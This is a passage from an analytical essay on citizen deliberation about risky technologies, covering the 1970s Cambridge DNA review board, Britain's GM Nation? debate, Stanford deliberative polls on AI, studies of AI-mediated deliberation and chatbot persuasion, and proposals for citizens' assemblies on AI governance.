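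The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, and it later extended the moratorium. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the supporters and opponents would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists because the dispute was among scientists and few would come without a settled view.

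Sullivan picked nine residents, whom Cramer names in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. They were the city's health commissioner, a doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, two former city councillors, a neighbourhood activist and a university specialist in environmental policy. None of them did biological research. One had left before the board reported.

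They could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and ran themselves like a jury. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, writes that they required the scientists to prove the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

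In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the national guidelines, with extra conditions. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) turned most of its advice into law. Laboratories had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to detect any that survived in workers' guts. Experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment had to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The city banned anything more hazardous and set up a permanent committee to inspect the laboratories. The city could fine offenders $200 a day or close them.

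Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined a 9–0 vote for the ordinance. He also filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Scientists on both sides had praised the board. George Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed but thought the rule about weakened bacteria was stricter than necessary, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

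The rules did not drive the research away. In 1980 the council revived the board to study commercial manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). Two years later, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to take samples from the sewers and answer the city's questions. Scheffler argues that local rules helped biotechnology companies because investors knew what a city would allow. By 2024 about ninety communities in Greater Boston had such rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

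The case strongly suggests that laypeople can follow technical evidence, though they may need a lot of time. The board spent a hundred hours, far more than a deliberative poll allows. The case is weaker evidence about the public as a whole, because Sullivan chose people already active in civic life and nearly half of them worked in health care. The board also took its main safety standards from the national guidelines, so it was mostly checking the experts' work.

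The board also answered a narrow question, treating the philosophical issues raised by genetic engineering as "beyond the scope of our charge". George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the Cambridge debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored bioterrorism. A modern panel on engineered pandemics would have to spend much of its time on bioterrorism.

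### Who came to GM Nation?

In the summer of 2003, Britain held a public debate called GM Nation? on whether to grow genetically modified (GM) crops commercially. It was open to everyone, and one of its official aims was to tell the government what people thought "at the grass roots level" (quoted in Gaskell 2004, *Science policy and society*). It began with six regional events, which led to somewhere between 400 and 700 local meetings. People returned about 37,000 feedback forms, according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*.

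Of the people who filled in the forms, 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain and only 8% were happy to eat GM food, according to a press report reprinted in GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. But people chose whether to attend, and those with strong opinions had the most reason to do so. Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate, accepted that open meetings would inevitably miss the average member of the public, according to GMWatch's *UK GM debate tense start*.

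Independent evaluators later surveyed the wider population and found 36% opposed to GM, 13% in favour and 39% undecided, according to GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised*. The survey and the forms didn't ask identical questions, so the gap between 54% and 36% only roughly shows how unrepresentative the meetings were. The undecided 39% may be the more useful figure, because people who haven't made up their minds have the most to gain from a discussion but rarely seek one out.

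The open meetings accurately reflected public distrust of government regulation of GM food. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) says that 79% of Britons in the survey wanted organisations separate from government to regulate it. But 56% also thought GM crops could help people in developing countries. A minister who relied on the feedback forms would have known that people were worried but underestimated how open they were to persuasion.

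The organisers had foreseen this problem and recruited ten smaller groups of people with little knowledge of GM or involvement in it. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and learned about GM in between. Members became more convinced of the medical benefits and also more worried about the risks. They wanted to delay GM crops, while just over half of the people in the open debate wanted to rule them out permanently. These groups were closer to a deliberative poll than the rest of GM Nation?, but ten groups were too few to measure national opinion.

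Many participants were cynical because nobody had settled what the government would do with the results. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until June 2003, told the Open University that the debate was run on the cheap because the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". In March 2004 ministers approved one variety of GM maize under strict conditions, and its maker abandoned it within weeks. The Cambridge board was far smaller, but its members knew the council was waiting for their answer.

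### Stanford's polls on AI

Fishkin now directs the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has run several deliberative polls on AI. Its largest poll, however, was on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part, according to Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab. This shows that a deliberative poll can include people from many countries, but it didn't measure what they think of AI.

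The next big forum, which Facebook's owner Meta helped to organise, was about chatbots. In it, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed questions such as whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to use them for romantic relationships. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, compared the participants with 1,108 people who did not deliberate. After deliberating, participants viewed AI more positively, especially if they had known little about it before.

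An earlier poll on AI in government, also described by Stanford CDDRL, had a similar result. Participants learned how AI might help decide where refugees live, which unemployed people get help and which prisoners get parole, and they became more supportive of using it. But the GM groups had become more worried about risks as they learned more. Learning about a technology can evidently make people more or less supportive of it, so a company that expects deliberation to reassure the public, or a campaigner who expects it to cause alarm, might be wrong.

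In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national poll on a Colorado law about AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado took part. They discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of the companies that build and use such systems. The control groups had 273 and 67 people.

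In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a weaker one that mainly requires disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports that the two chambers passed the new version by 57–6 and 34–1. So the participants had studied proposals that legislators dropped seven months later. Their views on the right to appeal against a machine's decision, for example, would still be relevant, but not those on the details of the old law.

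In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that can plan and act for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Academics and nonprofits checked the briefing for balance. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses but became more open to them with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

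These answers are useful to a company designing a product. But a participant who thought nobody should build more powerful agents would have had little chance to say so in a discussion about how to deploy them. The lab has also polled people about AI-powered wearable devices, again with Meta. The companies in these forums have an obvious interest in learning what customers will accept, but less reason to pay to hear that customers want them to stop.

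### What 202 people can and can't show

Suppose that after the national poll 57% of the 202 participants and 50% of the 273 controls supported a rule. The seven-point gap might come from deliberation, or the organisers might have drawn a higher share of supporters into the participant group.

The seven-point gap is too small to rule out chance by the usual convention. For a share near 50%, the standard error, a measure of how much the share would typically vary from one random sample to another, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 divided by the number of people. That gives 3.5 percentage points for 202 people and 3.0 points for 273. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.6 points. Researchers usually require a gap of at least 1.96 times its standard error, which here is about 9 points.

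| Comparison | Participants | Controls | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado residents, October 2025 | 52 | 67 | 18 points |
| National poll, October 2025 | 202 | 273 | 9 points |
| Chatbot forum, four countries combined | 1,545 | 1,108 | 4 points |

Surveying the same people before and after they deliberate lets researchers account for any difference between participants and controls that existed at the start. If participants began at 57% and controls at 50%, and nobody changed their mind, the second survey alone would still show a seven-point gap, but comparing the changes in each group would show a difference of zero.

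Comparing the two groups' changes can also make the estimate more precise, because most people give the same answer twice and so add no noise to the change. If one person in ten switched sides in each group, the changes would need to differ by only about 6 points to show an effect, so a real 7-point effect would be detectable. The advantage shrinks as more people switch. If a quarter of each group switched, simply subtracting the first answers from the final ones would be no more precise than comparing the final answers alone, and the threshold would return to 9 points.

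The real uncertainty is somewhat larger than these figures. People in the same small group hear the same arguments and influence one another, so 202 participants provide less information than 202 people interviewed separately. There is also no formula that can correct for the people who declined the invitation. If cautious people stay home because the subject frightens them, a bigger sample will underrepresent them too.

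### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

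In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people. They asked how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That rise in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%", which Kestin and Soares record as 50% and 70%. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Most of the movement came from people who had heard less about the subject beforehand.

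| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' result comes from only two people. The pattern among the others is clearer and easy to explain, since people who had already read a lot about AI risk had probably seen most of Soares's arguments. Only one person had heard nothing about AI risk before, so the event can't show how complete beginners would react.

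Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who come to a talk with such a title are not typical. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement. Like GM Nation?, the event attracted people who already cared. About half of the attendees are also missing from the matched results.

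The study also had no control group. The event probably caused most of the rise, since 89 people are unlikely to have become so much more worried in an hour without it. But the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the speaker's manner, the mood of the room or, even in an anonymous survey, a wish to give the expected answer. A more informative comparison would have been an equally good talk by a sceptic to a similar audience. If newcomers had then lowered their estimates by 12 points, the Harvard result would mainly show that newcomers tend to believe the first good speaker they hear.

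Soares's role in the study adds to this concern. He runs an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, he was the main speaker, and he helped to write up the results. The paper reports its numbers openly, including those for experts, so there is no particular reason to suspect the analysis. The conflict of interest matters more for the design, which gave the worried side a speaker and a book but left a moderator to present the sceptical side.

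People also became more confident in their estimates, and the least informed group in the table gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares interpret the link between higher estimates and greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. But good deliberation should make some people less sure, and the added confidence may instead mean that an hour with one advocate made a hard question look easier than it is.

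### Asking about extinction directly

It is unclear whether any mini-public, a small group chosen by lot to resemble a population, has ever been asked directly about human extinction or about what chance of catastrophe is acceptable. The Cambridge board considered a danger that Vellucci thought could be "as destructive as a full scale monster", but it treated it as a public health matter in one city, and its members weren't chosen by lot. The South Korean panel was chosen by lot, but it was asked about two reactors.

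The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament left the disagreement about probability unresolved, and citizens can't be expected to settle it in a weekend. The organisers of such a poll could instead ask what benefits, if any, would justify a 3% chance of extinction, which is the experts' estimate for AI, and then repeat the question for the superforecasters' estimate of 0.4% and for one in ten million. The answers would be useful whichever group of forecasters turned out to be right.

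The organisers could also test for the problem seen at the Harvard event by having half of the small groups hear the worried expert first and the other half hear the sceptic first. If the order made a large difference to the final answers, the participants would need more time. With 100 people in each half, only a gap of about 14 percentage points or more would stand out from chance. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 770 people in each half, or 1,540 in total, which is roughly as many as took part in the chatbot forum.

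The survey would also need an option for people who think it is too early to choose. In the survey after GM Nation?, 85% of Britons said not enough was known about the long-term health effects of GM food to make any decision.

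## Can AI help many more people deliberate?

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, point out that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members and that even well-funded deliberative polls rarely exceed a few hundred, so a poll of 1,540 people would be large. Part of what limits their size is the time it takes to read what participants write. If 10,000 people each wrote 65 words about what risk of extinction they would accept, someone reading 240 words a minute would need 45 hours to read all 650,000 words. A language model could process them in minutes for very little money.

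AI could sort and summarise those comments, draft a statement that the group might accept, or talk to each person separately. Researchers have tested all three uses, though mostly on subjects other than extinction.

### Sorting the comments

In 2015, long before modern chatbots, Taiwan used Polis, an open-source website for large discussions, to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They can't reply to each other, which makes it hard to start a quarrel. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map, divides them into groups, and looks for statements that every group tends to accept.

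Suppose 1,000 people vote on two statements about AI and the software finds a group of 700 and a group of 300.

| Invented statement | Agree in group of 700 | Agree in group of 300 | Agree overall | Product of the two groups' shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should stop building more powerful AI | 95% | 10% | 69.5% | 0.10 |
| Companies should report serious accidents within a day | 66% | 68% | 66.6% | 0.45 |

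An ordinary vote count ranks the first statement higher. Polis ranks the second well ahead because it multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, with a small correction for groups that cast few votes. A large group therefore can't push a statement to the top by itself, however strongly it agrees.

The votes don't include reasons, though. The larger group might want accident reports as a first step towards a ban, while the smaller one might want them so that companies can fix faults and carry on. One Dutch organisation stopped using Polis after a single experiment because the statements Polis identified as consensus weren't really connected. For existential-risk priorities, the map of disagreements may be more useful than the list of shared views.

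Language models can also summarise the reasons people give. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Weinberg also warns that summaries tend to lose unusual views. If 200 of 10,000 people say that a new transit plan will hurt one immigrant neighbourhood, the software may file that concern under "community impact" or omit it.

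*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) supports that warning. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten questions and tested how well 18 language models summarised them. The summaries consistently gave too little space to minority positions. The researchers also tested whether language models could replace people as judges of the summaries, but the correlation between the models' ratings and human ratings never exceeded 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement). A small model trained specially to judge summaries reached about 0.48. Newer models may do better, but one chatbot's approval of another's summary gives an organiser only weak evidence that the summary is good.

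### Drafting a statement with the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is meant to write statements that a whole group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on groups of about five people in Britain. Each person privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the top few statements.

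The members then ranked the drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce new drafts, which the members also ranked. They then chose between the best early draft and the best revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

The experiments had 5,734 participants. To compare the machine with people, the researchers chose one member of each of 75 six-person groups as mediator, gave them some training, and offered a bonus for writing the statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's lead was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs with no criticisms to work from, so the result doesn't show that it would beat a professional. Tessler and colleagues say the machine's main advantages are speed and scale.

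Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The score rose by about 8 points on average. Since one person changing sides in a group of five moves the score by 40, this is roughly equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. Agreement didn't rise in other groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But it rose similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the increase may be due to mediation in general rather than to AI.

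The machine represented minority views better than the summarisers did. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first drafts and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran an online assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, who met for three one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard from no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts. People can discuss prisons adequately with general knowledge, but a group discussing engineered pandemics without a briefing might agree on something false.

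### What happened after 2024

It is unclear whether any independent team has repeated the experiment with people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a machine-scored re-test that imitated the system with a small open model. It found no clear benefit from generating more drafts. On one measure of how badly a statement fitted the least satisfied member's views, a single draft scored 15.54 and the best of fifty scored 15.55. This is weak evidence against the original experiment, because the models used there were trained on thousands of human ratings. But it suggests that a city council couldn't get the same results just by giving an ordinary chatbot the same instructions.

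Other critics object to the goal. *Towards Automating Deliberation?* argues that the machine overvalues agreement and keeps participation private, so people only produce and rate opinions. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post, calls for AI to strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe says Habermas himself never thought deliberation should be organised to produce consensus.

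Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this, saying that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, and that a good statement can contain several views. That is a reasonable defence, but a system that selects drafts for approval will tend to favour vague ones. If one member of a group would accept a 3% chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for cancer and another wouldn't accept a one-in-a-million chance, both could still endorse "AI should be developed responsibly, with proper safeguards", and the group would have decided nothing. Organisers who want to learn about existential-risk priorities could instead ask the machine to write the best version of each side's position and have that side's supporters criticise it.

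Tessler, Evans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that a statement meant to please thousands might be short and bland. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten and finding a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, and finally one for everyone. People could read all 111 statements and see where their view had disappeared. An unusual opinion could disappear at the first stage, because if 100 of the 1,000 people hold it and are spread evenly, each table has only one of them. The machine's record with minorities suggests that the opinion would often survive this stage, but the published experiments used groups of no more than five.

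Software can't remove the need for people to think. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI makes the mediator faster but doesn't reduce the work for participants, who must still read, write and come back. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would in a sense allow almost unlimited numbers to take part, but people would learn nothing about a subject from having a representative discuss it for them. Enríquez and colleagues sensibly say that AI should make information easier to get but should not speed up the deliberation itself.

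### Do chatbots change minds the way deliberation does?

The third use is private conversation. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term or ask someone why they hold a view, at any hour and for as long as the person wants. It can also push people towards a conclusion without their noticing.

*DeliberationBench*, published in March 2026, offers a way to check for this. It uses 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that had measured how deliberation changed people's opinions. For the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading language models. Three-quarters discussed one of the policy topics, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said their views had changed.

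Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The link was statistically significant for the American political questions and for a set of questions about chatbots, and the control group showed no such link. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

This is mildly good news, because a chatbot that pushed everyone towards its maker's politics would probably not have matched the polls. But the comparison used averages, which don't show whether people moved closer together or further apart. Suppose two people rate a proposal 4 and 6 out of 10. After a deliberative poll both might rate it 6, and after talking to a chatbot they might rate it 3 and 9. The average rises from 5 to 6 either way. Something like this may have happened, because the gap between Democrats and Republicans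 shrank by 0.31 points in the original polls but didn't shrink after the chatbot conversations. The paper suggests that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but it didn't test this.

We also can't tell much from a match in direction about why people changed their minds. Someone can reach the same view by weighing an argument or by trusting a chatbot that sounds confident. The models' training data may also include reports of the original polls, which would make the match less impressive. If a chatbot disagrees with a poll, the chatbot could be right, for example because it has newer facts. The paper accepts this last point and says that developers shouldn't train models to imitate the polls.

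The choice of proposals also matters. Thirty-four of the 65 came from the chatbot forum that Meta helped to organise, and they concern how chatbots should behave. None addresses whether anyone should build more powerful AI, or what risk of catastrophe is acceptable. A model could therefore pass this test and still steer people on the questions that matter most to its maker.

### When the chatbot wants to win

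The models in that study were told to discuss, whereas Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, told models to persuade. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities, first released the paper in June 2026. It covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Human persuaders from the general public could win £10, and the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

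| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, while a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had collected for the charity for years raised it by about 7p.

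The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders had made more false claims.

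Using chatbots to brief citizens on extinction risk is worrying because few people know enough about the subject to spot a mistake. At the Harvard event, newcomers raised their estimates of the danger by 12 points after an hour with one persuasive speaker. An AI instructed to alarm or reassure people could have similar one-on-one conversations with millions of them at once.

These effects mostly faded, however. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero, and there was no detectable effect on donations from either. Most people who talked to the AI were therefore not lastingly persuaded, but a campaign that reached them the week before a vote wouldn't need a lasting effect.

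The two studies are compatible, because similar models can inform people or overwhelm them, depending partly on instructions that the user never sees. The persuasion study also suggests a simple precaution, which is for organisers to limit a chatbot to short, slow messages. This would also make the chatbot less informative, but that seems acceptable in a discussion where participants have whole days to ask questions.

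### Who runs the moderator?

Those hidden instructions become a bigger problem when the subject is AI. Suppose a government asks 10,000 people whether companies should be allowed to build systems more capable than today's, and uses one company's model to brief them, sort their comments and draft the conclusions. That company could lose billions if the answer is no. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

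A Habermas Machine could put some views at a disadvantage without anyone cheating. It predicts how each person will rank the drafts, and it might be slightly worse at predicting the views of people who want a ban, perhaps because few of them were in its training data. The group might then never see the draft those people would have liked best. Tessler and colleagues looked for political slant in their system and found no sign that it explained people's changes of mind, but they asked about subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage, on which Google has much less at stake.

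Switching to another company's model may not help much. The six models in *DeliberationBench* shifted people's views in nearly the same way, so if they share a bias, comparing them won't reveal it. All AI companies have some interest in the public being comfortable with AI. A model that a public body runs and outsiders can inspect would be safer, though it would probably be trained on much of the same text.

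Weinberg notes that deliberation software, unlike voting machines, has almost no international monitoring standards. He wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves rare opinions, and would bar tools that fail from public use. He also wants publicly funded open-source platforms, and staff in public bodies who understand what they are buying. He thinks participants should be able to see how the software classified their comments and object to mistakes. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues similarly propose showing people the system's predictions about them so that they can correct errors, and letting a human facilitator edit the drafts. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models separate from formal decisions.

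Most of these safeguards need money or new institutions, but an organiser could do one useful check in an afternoon. They could pick 400 of the 10,000 comments at random and have people read them, which would take under two hours at 65 words each. An opinion held by 2% of participants would turn up about eight times. If the AI's summary left it out, the organiser wouldn't need to trust any company's model to know that something had gone wrong.

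### Larger trials

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, has tried to reach people across the world with its Global Dialogues on AI. For each round, it recruits roughly 1,000 people online from dozens of countries. They answer questions in several languages, write comments and vote on each other's comments. The project found that people tend to trust their chatbots more than the companies that make them, which suggests that many wouldn't think about the company if a chatbot moderated their discussion.

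The Dialogues include countries that most polls on AI leave out. But 1,000 people from 60 countries is about 17 per country, and with 17 people the margin of error for a result near 50% is about 24 points. The rounds therefore provide some evidence about internet users worldwide but very little about individual countries such as Kenya or Peru. They also leave out the more than 2 billion people who are offline. Participants see what others think but don't spend a weekend questioning experts, so the Dialogues are closer to a thoughtful survey than to a deliberative poll. The global online consultation on AI that some people have proposed would have to address the same gaps.

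In Japan, the software engineer Takahiro Anno has used such tools in electoral politics. When he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, an AI version of him answered about 8,600 questions from voters. He came fifth, with over 150,000 votes. The next year he founded a party, Team Mirai, which published its manifesto online and let people discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot turned their suggestions into proposed edits, and the party decided which to accept. Team Mirai won a seat in the upper house in July 2025 and 11 in the lower house in February 2026.

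Team Mirai's tools let people see what became of their suggestions, which GM Nation? did not. But participants chose themselves, as they did in GM Nation?, and people who dislike computers are unlikely to use one to edit a manifesto. The counts of questions and votes show that participation grew, but finding out whether it improved would take surveys before and after, a control group and some test of what people had learned. Most of the exchanges were also between one citizen and a machine, so a supporter of nuclear power might never have met an opponent.

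Using AI to run discussions may keep some people away. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than an identical one run by humans, and they expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. The difference was smaller among those who thought AI was good for society. This would be a bigger problem in a debate on whether AI is too dangerous to build than in one on housing, because the people most likely to think it is too dangerous might decline to take part, and even a fair summary would then omit their views.

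## What could a citizens' assembly on AI decide, and would anyone act on it?

Within seven months of ChatGPT's launch, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that citizens chosen by lot should help to govern AI. Early in 2024, Landemore wrote of plans to launch a permanent global citizens' assembly at a UN summit that September, but this did not happen. The following March, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that such a body was being set up, but that it would start with climate change. By December 2026 there were several designs for an assembly on AI, though no global assembly appears to have had both a budget and a date for its first meeting.

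### The designs on offer

Landemore proposes the fastest plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution for AI that shows where regions disagree. People would then discuss and correct the draft online. If time allowed, national assemblies and referendums would follow, and the UN could convene a global assembly to ratify or replace the result.

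The first stage looks technically possible. Landemore points out that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But none of the three chatbots she relies on is officially available in mainland China, so the consultation would miss most people in one of the two countries with the most influence over the pace of AI. She concedes that an unrepresentative consultation would have limited legitimacy, and compares it to early democratic constitutions, which men wrote without women and later generations corrected.

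Deciding what role AI companies should play is harder. In DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz, who promotes citizens' assemblies, says that when AI companies consult the public, they choose the questions and don't have to follow the answers. She asks whether such consultations can ever be real oversight. A month after Landemore's own plan appeared, she joined Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, in calling for an assembly on the pace of frontier AI that would be independent of both companies and governments. The two plans are compatible only if the companies pay for the first stage and then give up control.

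A coalition called the Citizens' Track wants to connect assemblies to official talks. It launched in Geneva in July 2026, during the week of the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its white paper, as summarised in Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the coalition asks leaders to create "docking points", where officials would have to consider citizens' conclusions. In its *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Connected by Data asks the UN to identify questions for public deliberation and invite assemblies around the world to report back to the 2027 Dialogue.

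Connected by Data, a British nonprofit, set out five options in 2024. Citizens could review the AI summits and their scientific reports, sit in an independent global assembly, hold linked local dialogues, or take part in a large online process. The fifth option, adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects, is the cheapest but would leave little time for a difficult topic.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a narrower plan for the United States. After a three-month briefing, a council of 100 randomly selected citizens would serve for two years. It would choose three model constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains its AI to follow. Companies, research groups and anyone with 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. A company could ignore all three constitutions, but it would lose access to federal contracts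 that required one.

| Proposal | Who takes part | Who convenes it | What it decides | Why anyone would comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore, August 2026 | Chatbot users first, later people chosen by lot | AI companies first, later governments and the UN | What AI is for and what it must never do | Damage to reputation, loss of access to research and chips |
| Landemore and Tang, September 2026 | An assembly representative of humanity | A body independent of companies and governments | The pace of frontier AI | Each rival's confidence that the others are complying |
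| Citizens' Track, 2026 | Local groups, national and transnational assemblies | A coalition of nonprofits and universities | Questions linked to the UN talks | Officials' promise to consider the results |
| Connected by Data, 2024 | Depends on the option | Depends on the option | Depends on the option | Mostly public pressure |
| Frazier, June 2026 | 100 Americans chosen by lot | The US government | Which values a model for federal use must follow | Federal contracts |

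The Citizens' Track on AI has gone furthest in practice. Its website lists workshops to design a toolkit for local meetings and about 30 supporting organisations, with Connected by Data as interim secretariat. The coalition has possible audiences in the 2027 Dialogue and an AI summit in Geneva the same year, but in its white paper it was still asking funders to pay for the wider system. Frazier's council exists only as an essay. OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI, but that doesn't mean it would pay for an assembly that might tell it to slow down.

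Lack of money can't fully explain the delay. France's climate convention had a budget of a little over €5 million, less than 2% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. A global assembly would need more for travel and interpreters, but several funders in the field could afford one.

Smaller assemblies have found hosts more easily. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* mentions a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and a series of panels in Utah. Such groups can advise a county on how its offices should use AI, but they have little influence over what OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory trains.

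### Is the race a stag hunt?

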